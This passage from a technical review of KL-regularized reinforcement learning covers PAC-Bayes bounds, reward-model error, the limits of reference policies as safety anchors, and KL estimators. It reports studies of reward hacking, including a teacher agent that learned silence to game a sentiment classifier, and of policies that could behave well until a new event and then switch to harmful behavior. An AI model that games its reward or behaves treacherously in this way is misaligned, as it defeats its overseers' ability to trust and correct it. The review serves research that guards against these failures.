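if the rule would have chosen the recorded action, and 1 otherwise. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, and the records are independent, so a standard PAC-Bayes bound applies. Undoing the factor τ gives a bound on the reward. Write V for the policy's true mean reward, V̂ for the clipped estimate and C for KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ), where P is the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

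V ≥ V̂ − √( 2 · (1/τ − V̂) · C / (τ(n−1)) ) − 2C / (τ(n−1)).

The KL now appears in a theorem about true reward, but clipping loosens the bound because the slack is roughly proportional to 1/τ. For a KL of 20 nats, τ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the slack is 0.85 with 10,000 records and 0.08 with a million. The ordinary PAC-Bayes slack for 20 nats and 10,000 cases was 0.038.

A PAC-Bayes prior can't depend on the data, but London and Sandler point out that it may generate the data. The service fixed its logging policy before the log existed, so it can build the prior from that policy. London and Sandler use a normal distribution centered on the logging policy's parameters. If Q is also normal with the same spread σ₀, the KL is the squared distance between the two centers divided by 2σ₀². The bound therefore suggests penalizing the distance from the logging policy's parameters.

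In their experiments, this penalty beat the usual one, which pulls parameters toward zero, whenever the logging policy was better than choosing at random. It was competitive with an earlier method that penalizes the estimate's variance. However, they set the penalty's strength with a tunable coefficient, so the objective they minimized was no longer the bound.

### How often could the bound certify an improvement?

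Sakhi and colleagues removed the coefficient and optimized the bound directly. They propose finding the policy with the highest guaranteed reward and deploying it only if that guarantee exceeds the logging policy's reward, which can be estimated almost exactly from the log. Otherwise, the service keeps the logging policy and collects more data. They argue that tuning a coefficient on held-out records would reintroduce the problem, because developers would choose it using the same unreliable estimates.

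They tested the rule on four labeled datasets. For each example, a logging policy chose a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. They trained this policy on 5% of the training data and used the other 95% to generate the log, so the prior was independent of the log. They set τ to one over the number of actions and varied the logging policy from nearly uniform to sharply peaked.

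The last column of the table gives the approximate slack for a policy with zero KL from the prior, under the slightly tighter form of London and Sandler's bound that Sakhi and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Logged decisions | Actions | Parameters | Slack at zero KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 57,000 | 10 | 7,840 | 0.18 |
| EMNIST-b | 107,160 | 47 | 36,848 | 0.63 |
| NUS-WIDE-128 | 153,700 | 81 | 10,368 | 0.92 |
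| Mediamill | 29,444 | 101 | 12,120 | 2.5 |

Rewards can't exceed 1, so on Mediamill this bound is useless even before the policy changes. It certified no improvement on any dataset with any logging policy tested.

Sakhi and colleagues derived two better bounds. One applies a tighter PAC-Bayes inequality to the same clipped estimate and is provably never worse than the earlier bound. It certified an improvement in most settings but sometimes failed to do so on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was sharply peaked.

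The other bound separates three sources of error: which contexts were sampled, how much clipping distorts the estimate, and which actions the logging policy took. Only the last involves large weights, and the bound uses their actual size under the new policy instead of the worst case, 1/τ. It also subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterward. Subtracting 0.5 shifts rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5, which cuts the variance factor to a quarter, but the bound must then allow for half of the largest possible clipping error. For Mediamill with a uniform logging policy, the slack at zero KL falls from 2.5 to less than 0.2. This version certified an improvement in every setting.

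On test data, the bounds with the best guarantees also produced the policies with the highest true reward. But the policies were small, with one linear score per action. A policy that starts with random parameters must narrow their distribution to act more decisively, and the KL this adds grows with the number of parameters. Halving every parameter's spread adds 0.32 nats per parameter, or about 2,500 nats for the FashionMNIST policy. The same change would add 2.2 billion nats for a model with 7 billion weights.

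### Repeated deployment

A service that updates its policy every week soon has logs from many policies, each trained on the records of those before it. The earlier bounds assume a single logging policy. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the guarantee to this case. It shrinks large weights with a logarithm instead of a hard clip. For a reward of 1 and a smoothing constant λ of 0.01, a weight of 2 counts as 1.98, a weight of 100 as 69 and a weight of 10,000 as 462.

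If each round adds m records, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true reward after k rounds is at least its smoothed estimate minus

(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λ · k · m).

The statement holds for all rounds at once. With a KL of 20 nats, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records per round, the slack is 0.23 after one round and 0.023 after ten. The prior represents the original policy throughout, so the KL measures how far the policy has moved since the start. Replacing the prior with the latest policy each round would break the proof, because that policy depends on the earlier records.

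Haddouche and Sakhi also bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One term in this bound is λ times the average of 1/π(a|x) over rounds, where a is the best action and π is the policy that collected that round's data. A round adds 1,000 to the average's sum if its policy takes the best action once in 1,000 times, but 2 if it does so half the time. Redeployment therefore helps when better policies also collect more records of the best actions. In their experiments, the sequential methods clearly outperformed training on a single batch.

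All these guarantees concern the logged reward. If people finish shows they later regret watching, a guarantee of a higher completion rate still holds, but it doesn't cover their satisfaction.

### Three kinds of error in RLHF

RLHF replaces the recorded reward with a learned reward model's score. Developers measure the policy's objective, the proxy reward minus the KL penalty, on n prompts with K sampled responses to each. Tang and colleagues analyze how far this measurement can be from the true objective, which uses the true reward and the exact KL. The policy generates its own responses, so the sampling error involves no importance weights.

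They split the gap into sampling error, reward-shift error and KL-clipping error. The last arises because developers estimate the KL from log probability ratios and may clip extreme ones at a threshold c. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βc) · ( √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2nK) ) ).

Here Q and P are distributions over the policy's parameters, and the PAC-Bayes KL appears nowhere else. More prompts shrink both terms, while more responses per prompt shrink only the second.

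More testing can't reduce the reward-shift error. This error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by the coverage coefficient from the chi-squared inequality.

Suppose developers choose one of 100 saved checkpoints, with β = 0.1, 95% confidence and log ratios that never exceed c = 5. The reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the coverage coefficient is 5.

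| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Sampling error | Reward-shift error | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective does not directly affect the reward-shift bound, because the proxy and true objectives subtract the same penalty and it cancels when Tang and colleagues compare them. The penalty can help indirectly by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, but a small KL does not ensure a small coverage coefficient.

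Coverage can also be poor when the policy hasn't moved. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data but 25% of the prompts the policy receives in use. This mismatch alone gives a coverage coefficient of 2.6, and no penalty on the policy can lower it. Collecting comparisons on the prompts the policy receives and the responses it gives would lower it.

Clipping log ratios at a lower threshold reduces the sampling error but makes the measured penalty less accurate. If the true KL is 10 nats per response and the threshold is 5, the clipping term is at least 5β, however many responses developers sample. Tang and colleagues recommend a threshold that clips a smaller fraction of responses as the sample grows. Their rule clips about 14% of responses in the setting of the table's second row.

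Their proof for general posteriors has a gap because they choose the best value of a free parameter for each posterior after the data arrive. Banerjee and Montúfar identified the same mistake in two earlier bounds. Fixing a list of values in advance would repair the proof but make the sampling term slightly larger. The gap doesn't affect the checkpoint example, because its KL is always ln 100, so developers can choose the parameter beforehand.

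Developers also can't compute the full bound, because it contains the reward model's unobservable error, and the paper has no experiments.

Tang and colleagues describe a concurrent analysis by Li and colleagues, released in January 2026, that uses algorithmic stability instead of PAC-Bayes. It assumes a linear reward model and an exact KL penalty. Stability measures how much the result of training changes when one training example changes. Like PAC-Bayes, it addresses the gap between a sample and its population, so it would not remove a bias that all raters share.

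### Which conditions hold where?

| Condition | Logged bandits | RLHF with a learned reward model | Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards are true rewards | Yes, if the log records the outcome that matters | No | Only if the checker is correct |
| Prior fixed before the data | Yes, built from the logging policy | Possible with fresh prompts, but not standard | Possible with fresh problems, but not standard |
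| KL taken over decision rules | Yes | No, over responses | No, over responses, if there is a penalty at all |
| Importance weights controlled | Yes, by clipping or smoothing | Not by a KL cap, when relating reward-model error to the new policy | Not needed when the policy generates fresh responses |

True rewards alone would not be enough to put language models in the first column. Suppose a chatbot's log recorded the true reward and probability of every response. A 1,000-token response might have a probability of e^(−500) under both the old and new policies. With τ = 0.01, its weight would be e^(−500)/0.01, so the estimated reward would be practically zero and the bound would be useless. Clipping the ratio of the two probabilities would avoid this, but London and Sandler note that their proof would no longer work, because the estimate would not be an average over decision rules. Sakhi and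 colleagues used at most 101 actions in their experiments.

Automatic checkers avoid this difficulty because they can score new responses from the policy itself. If the checker is correct and developers pick the best of 100 checkpoints on 10,000 fresh problems, they can be 95% confident that the chosen checkpoint's true success rate on similar problems is no more than 0.02 below its measured rate. This guarantee depends on the number of checkpoints and problems, and it would be the same without a KL penalty in training.

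## Is the pretrained or fine-tuned reference policy a safe anchor?

The reference policy in RLHF is a model that learned to imitate people, either from web text (pretraining) or from demonstrations that developers selected (supervised fine-tuning). Using it as an anchor assumes that it gives a tiny probability to anything people would never do. If so, a KL budget keeps the trained policy from doing those things often.

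Both parts of this assumption can fail. People write scams, insults and confident falsehoods, so a model that imitates web text will sometimes produce them. Even if every demonstrator avoids a behavior, the model may still give it too high a probability, a, and a KL divergence of log(1/a) nats is enough to make it certain. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF by Korbak and colleagues, such a model is a prior that gives too much probability to unwanted behavior.

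### What imitation training leaves open

Training a model to predict people's text makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(trained policy ‖ model) small. Safety requires a small KL(trained policy ‖ people), which can be large even when the other two are small. This is because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points close to a third are close to each other.

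A trained policy can stay close in KL divergence to a model that closely imitates people and still be infinitely far from people. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. Suppose people never take a harmful action, while the model and the trained policy both take it 1% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ model) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and KL(trained policy ‖ model) is zero. But KL(trained policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something that people never do.

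The problem remains if the probability that people take the harmful action is tiny but not zero. In the table, people take it once in a trillion times, so a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from theirs.

| Model's probability of the action | KL(people ‖ model) (nats) | Nats from the model to certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
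| 1 in a trillion | 0 | 27.6 |

The middle column shows how much the model's predictions of people would improve if it learned the correct probability. In the first row, the model overestimates the action's probability a billionfold, but correcting this would improve its predictions by only a thousandth of a nat per response. Imitation training therefore does little to correct such errors.

An exact identity shows what is missing. Write t for people's distribution, p for the model's and q for the trained policy's:

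KL(q ‖ t) = KL(q ‖ p) + E over y from q of log( p(y)/t(y) ).

A KL budget caps the first term on the right. The last term measures how much the model overestimates the probability that people would write the trained policy's responses. If the model never overestimated a response's probability by more than a factor of 10, this term would be at most 2.3 nats. Imitation training does not impose such a limit, and reinforcement learning can move the policy toward the responses that the model overestimates most.

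### A switch after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for Solomonoff induction, a predictor that no computer can run exactly. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that could have generated the data. A program of L bits starts with weight 2^(−L), and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive.

Suppose the predictor has observed trusted people for a long time, and then an event E occurs that has never occurred before.

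1. Take any program in the average and add an instruction: once E has happened, follow a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward. Before E, run the original program.
2. The addition takes some number of bits, Δ. It has to describe the event, the reward function and a target for the reward, and include code to search for a policy that reaches the target. The new program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
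3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program in the average has such a variant, so when E happens, the variants hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of the high-reward policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy gives it.
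5. The log ratio of the two probabilities is at most Δ · ln 2, so the policy's KL divergence from the predictor is also at most Δ · ln 2 nats, over its whole remaining lifetime. (The theorem as printed has Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large, but the proof gives the smaller figure.)

A trained policy can copy the predictor with zero KL divergence until E happens and then switch to different behavior, even if the people the predictor imitates would never act that way.

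The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe, because 20 nats allows only 29 bits of added program, less than four characters of plain text. If the added program took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. But a long-running agent allowed 0.05 nats per token would have a total budget above 693 nats after about 14,000 tokens, and the KL divergence needed for the switch does not grow with the time the agent spends acting afterward.

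More imitation data helps very little. As the history gets longer, the simplest events that have never happened take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event could be far in the future, but some fairly simple new event can always happen now. For example, "the clock reaches step T" happens for the first time at step T and takes roughly log₂ T bits to describe. If the history is a thousand times longer, this event takes about 10 more bits to describe, and the reward target, which also depends on the history, takes a similar number more. Together they raise the limit by only about 14 nats.

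A much simpler predictor has the same weakness. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over how often people choose the harmful one of two actions, then updates on n demonstrations in which nobody does. It gives the harmful action a probability of 1/(n+2). A policy that is certain to take that action has a KL divergence from the predictor of 13.8 nats after a million demonstrations and 20.7 after a billion. In a situation that the predictor treats as entirely new, n is zero and the divergence is only 0.69 nats. If the predictor also treats the policy's own actions as evidence about people, each repetition in that situation adds less. A hundred harmful actions in a row add 4.6 nats in total, and the hundredth adds only 0.01.

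### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning, wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

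The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a good coefficient. Either the reward overwhelmed the penalty once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or the agent never learned one. So they designed a policy network that enforces a total KL budget for each episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

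With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies in each episode. For example, if an empty exchange takes 10 tokens and a friendly one takes 50, silence earns about 13 points per episode and friendliness earns at most about 5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for single spacing or constant silence, but the teacher used almost all of it to move toward silence.

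The researchers then doubled the episode length and continued training with the same total budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with 95% margins of between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
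| 20 nats vs. Mixtral | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 4.0% vs. 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs. Mixtral | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% |
| 20 nats vs. 10 nats | 17.7% vs. 82.3% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They infer that the 10-nat policy, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, is probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. This inference is weaker than it looks because the one-in-22,000 figure applies only to a policy that always shows the behavior, and the 10-nat teacher was only partly silent. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can show a behavior half the time even if the behavior's probability under the reference is one in 2 billion.

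The researchers also did not measure how often silent teachers appear in Mixtral's training data. Web text may include blank worksheets and broken transcripts, in which case Mixtral could be imitating its data accurately. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part of the assumption failed, although the teacher became worse either way.

The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can redirect a pretrained model toward a simple behavior with only a small KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test their further claim that policies with nearly optimal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons. They also say that the model and the training were too weak to validate the theorem directly, and they describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They did not test a fine-tuned reference policy, from which silence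 might have required a larger KL divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

The problem would disappear if the reference policy never overestimated how likely people are to take an action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines an imitator designed to have this property. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

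In the Great Wall example, suppose there are two plausible models of a careful expert. One corrects the user with probability 0.7, evades with probability 0.3 and never agrees. The other corrects with probability 0.6, evades with probability 0.2 and agrees with probability 0.2. The imitator corrects with probability 0.6, evades with probability 0.2, never agrees, and asks the expert with probability 0.2. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from this imitator also never agrees. A policy that never asks has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats, from the imitator.

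The imitator chooses the plausible models by ranking all models by their current weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true demonstrator's starting weight, the true demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probabilities are then never higher than the demonstrator's, so the last term of the identity, the average of log(p/t), can't be positive. Every policy within B nats of this imitator is therefore also within B nats of the demonstrator, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

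The imitator must also ask fewer questions over time, since one that always asked would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value. In their toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The theorem's bound on the expected sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example, which is too loose to be much use for predicting the number of questions in practice.

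They also prove that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. This bound is similarly loose. With the toy example's settings, it rules out nothing, even for a single step, unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶).

The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many contexts. Developers must also estimate the demonstrator's starting weight to choose α. If the models are limited to linear-time programs, the imitator is computable in principle but would have to track an enormous number of them. Cohen and colleagues call it intractable and could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward an approximation, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble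 without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same data could all overestimate the same behavior, and taking the minimum of their estimates would not correct that.

### How many questions would it need?

Michael Cohen presented the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "treacherous" models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until some critical decision and then predict a catastrophic action. If many such models each deviate at a different decision, the imitator may need a separate question to eliminate each one.

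Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong models. He also expected many of the treacherous ones to deviate at the same few important moments, so one question could eliminate them together. Christiano objected that the imitator is almost certain to ask at such moments, so a treacherous model would be more likely to succeed at another time.

They disagreed mainly about which kind of model has the shorter description and therefore the larger starting weight. Cohen thought that accurate models were probably simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also decide when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. He would not be surprised if, among models of a trillion bits, the accurate one needed 100 bits more than an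 effective treacherous one. The treacherous model would then start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. The imitator would be unworkable if the number of questions grew in proportion to this ratio. The question stayed open because neither had measurements of these description lengths.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, sketched a method that limits the number of questions if the harmful models' total weight is not too large compared with the true model's. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic demonstrators, but he worried about how much computation each answer would take. Efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, and running many could multiply the computation by the ratio of the harmful models' total weight to the true model's. He also asked whether waiting for help is always safe, since many systems might stop at once.

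Any anchor based on human behavior may also discourage useful actions that people wouldn't take. For example, people can recognize a cure for a disease without knowing the steps that lead to it, and those steps may look nothing like what people do now. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance.

### Reference policies that are too certain

A reference policy can also be too confident in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2021) studied simulated robots whose reference policies were neural networks trained to copy experts. In each state, the network outputs a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Away from the experts' paths, σ₀ fell toward zero, even though the network had no data there and μ₀ could be a poor action.

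If the trained policy's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its KL divergence from the reference is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

If a Gaussian policy has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and its mean differs from the Gaussian reference's by 0.5, the KL divergence is 1.6 nats when the reference's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats when it is 0.1, and 1,297 nats when it is 0.01. The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference's poor action, and when σ₀ is small, the penalty's gradient can become large enough to destabilize training. Setting a minimum for σ₀ would prevent the largest divergences, but the penalty would still pull the policy toward the same action.

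Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. This produced considerably better policies than earlier methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks. However, it also weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, where an optimizer can exploit uncertainty, according to the theorem about unprecedented events. The weaker penalty is useful if the reward is right and the reference is wrong, but it removes protection if the reward is wrong. The pessimistic imitator instead asks for help when it faces the same uncertainty. Rudner and colleagues' experiments used continuous actions, so they do not show how often language models become overconfident in this way.

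### Reading a measured rate of bad behavior

Developers can sample from a reference policy and count how often it deceives users or gives harmful advice, but a single overall rate can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose an unusual request appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If the reference policy responds harmfully to a tenth of these requests and to no others, its overall rate of harmful responses is one in a million.

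Making the behavior certain takes less KL divergence than the 13.8 nats that rate suggests, because the user, not the policy, supplies the request. Always responding harmfully to the request takes only 2.3 nats in those conversations, or 0.00002 nats averaged over all conversations, so it would use almost none of a KL budget set for the average conversation. Developers therefore need to measure the behavior's rate on particular kinds of prompts, including ones unlike the training data.

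If cleaner demonstrations make a behavior ten times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence needed to make that behavior certain rises by only 2.3 nats. A reduction on familiar prompts also may not carry over to new situations.

### What the anchor does exclude

The reference policy protects well against outputs to which it assigns extremely low probability. For example, a policy that always produced the high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search would have a KL divergence from the reference far above 10 or 20 nats. The anchor therefore works well against policies that exploit a reward model with one string of gibberish, but less well against simple behaviors that fit many contexts, such as silence.

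A cap on total variation distance would protect less than a cap on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions that become more likely under a total variation cap are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

Imitation may also be safe enough without further optimization. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and answers six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote the work on the silent teacher. The two positions are compatible because sampling from an imitator leaves a rare harmful action rare, whereas reinforcement learning can make it common.

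## Do reported KL values measure distance from the reference?

Reported KL values often don't measure distance from the reference, or do so only under conditions that training reports omit. The bounds in earlier sections assume the KL divergence is known, but developers can only estimate it from samples. The number in a training log may also be an average per token, describe an older policy's responses, or measure distance from a reference that has itself changed.

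The definition of KL divergence sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, too many for any computer to add up. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that exact calculation is hard even for some language models far simpler than neural networks. But a developer can sample a response and compute its probability under both policies, and every practical estimate starts from these two probabilities.

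### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described the three estimators that most training software uses. Draw a response y from the trained policy q, and let w = q(y)/p(y), where p is the reference policy. The estimators are

k1 = log w,

k2 = ½ (log w)²,

k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w.

Developers average one of these estimators over many samples. The KL divergence is defined as the expected value of k1, so k1 is right on average. In the first KL example, the reference policy agreed with a false belief 10% of the time and the trained policy 50% of the time, which gave a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. The table shows each estimator's value when the policy agrees and when it does not.

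| Estimator | If the response agrees | If it does not | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

A KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for any response that the trained policy gives less often than the reference policy. With four samples, the k1 estimate is below zero whenever at most one response agrees, which happens 31% of the time.

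k2 can't be negative and varies less, but here it is 44% too high on average. Its error is small when the policies are close. k3 adds 1/w − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the trained policy, so it leaves the average unchanged, and it tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the variation. k3 is never negative because log x is at most x − 1 for any positive x.

Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. A developer would need 40,000 samples with k1, but only about 200 with k3, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. At 0.5 nats, k3's advantage nearly disappeared: the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

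k3 can do much worse than k1 if the trained policy has almost stopped giving responses that the reference policy gives often. Suppose it keeps half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and gives the rest only once in a billion times. The true divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and k1 returns almost exactly that for every response a developer is likely to see. k3 returns 0.5 − 1 + 0.69 = 0.19. The missing 0.5 comes from the one response in a billion for which 1/w is 500 million. For whole responses, this shortfall can't exceed 1 nat. But developers usually apply k3 to each token and add up the results, and then the shortfall can recur at every token.

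### An exact sum at each token

Amini and colleagues reduce the variation in another way. At each position, their estimator computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, given the text sampled so far, and then adds these values up. k1 uses only the probabilities of the tokens that were picked. By the chain rule, the new estimate is right on average. It is never negative, and they prove that its variance is at most that of k1. Statisticians call this method Rao–Blackwellization. It takes little extra computation because a language model already computes the probabilities of all possible tokens when it picks one.

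To test the estimators, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive movie reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts and measured the trained model's divergence from the model before this training. The table gives the estimate and its standard deviation, combined over the prompts.

| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
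|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact sum at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The exact sum needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. k3's average was too low, and its estimates varied far more than k1's. Amini and colleagues trace the variation to negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model almost never wrote. They attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing some of these reviews in the sample would also lower it. The result doesn't carry over directly to training software that applies k3 token by token.

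They also used the exact sum in RLHF, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Reward and KL varied much less across five runs than with k1. They trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and KL, 76% were trained with the exact sum.

### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

An estimator can give the correct KL divergence on average and still fail as a training penalty. Training changes a policy's parameters along the gradient of the objective, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, so the penalty works as intended only if its gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence.

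Changing the parameters affects an estimator's average by changing both its value on each response and how often each response occurs. Software captures only one of these effects, depending on where developers put the estimate. If they subtract it from the reward, the algorithm treats it as a fixed score and makes responses with high estimates rarer. If they add it to the loss, the function that training minimizes, the software differentiates the estimate itself and leaves out the change in how often responses occur.

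k1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of log(q/p) is just the gradient of log q. Its average over the policy's own responses is

Σ q(y) · ∇ log q(y) = Σ ∇ q(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. A developer can therefore log a correct k1 value at every step, with a large β, and exert no pull toward the reference.

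In the two-outcome example, let a single parameter set the log odds of agreeing. At 50% agreement, the true KL divergence rises by 0.55 nats per unit of this parameter. The table gives the average gradient that each choice produces.

| Estimator | Average value (true value 0.51) | Gradient when in the reward (true value 0.55) | Gradient when in the loss (true value 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 |
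| k2 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

k2 gives the wrong value but, in the loss, the right gradient. k3 gives the right value but the wrong gradient in either place. Its two gradients add up to 0.55, so putting k3 in both the reward and the loss would be correct.

### What happens in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these choices on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They sampled responses from the current policy and used values of β from 0.05 to 1.

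| Estimator | Placement | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. In theory these runs should match training without a penalty, because the penalty's gradient averages zero. The stable runs did perform about as well as runs with no penalty, but Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient still adds noise.

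With k3 in the reward, accuracy partly or completely collapsed at every β. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the gradient's bias and variance. The bias can even make the penalty push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the reference policy evades a question half the time and the trained policy only 10% of the time, so more evasion would lower the KL divergence. k1 adds 1.61β to the reward for each evasive response. k3 is never negative, so it can't raise the reward. It subtracts 2.39β for an evasive response and only 0.14β for any other, which makes evasion even rarer.

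k3 in the loss is the form that GRPO made popular. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained stably because its gradient at each token is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ trained). This is still a penalty for moving away, but it has a different optimum. If we treat the answer to the Great Wall question as a single decision, the policy that results at β = 1 agrees with the user 39% of the time, compared with 28% under the intended penalty, and its divergence is 0.31 nats instead of 0.18. At β = 0.2 it agrees 85% of the time instead of 96%. The formula for the tilted policy, and every result that relies on it, therefore doesn't describe models trained this way.

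Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. But weaker penalties generally did better, and in an extra experiment on predicting the behavior of code, training without a penalty worked best. The answers were checkable, so these results measure accuracy and are little evidence of protection from a flawed reward.

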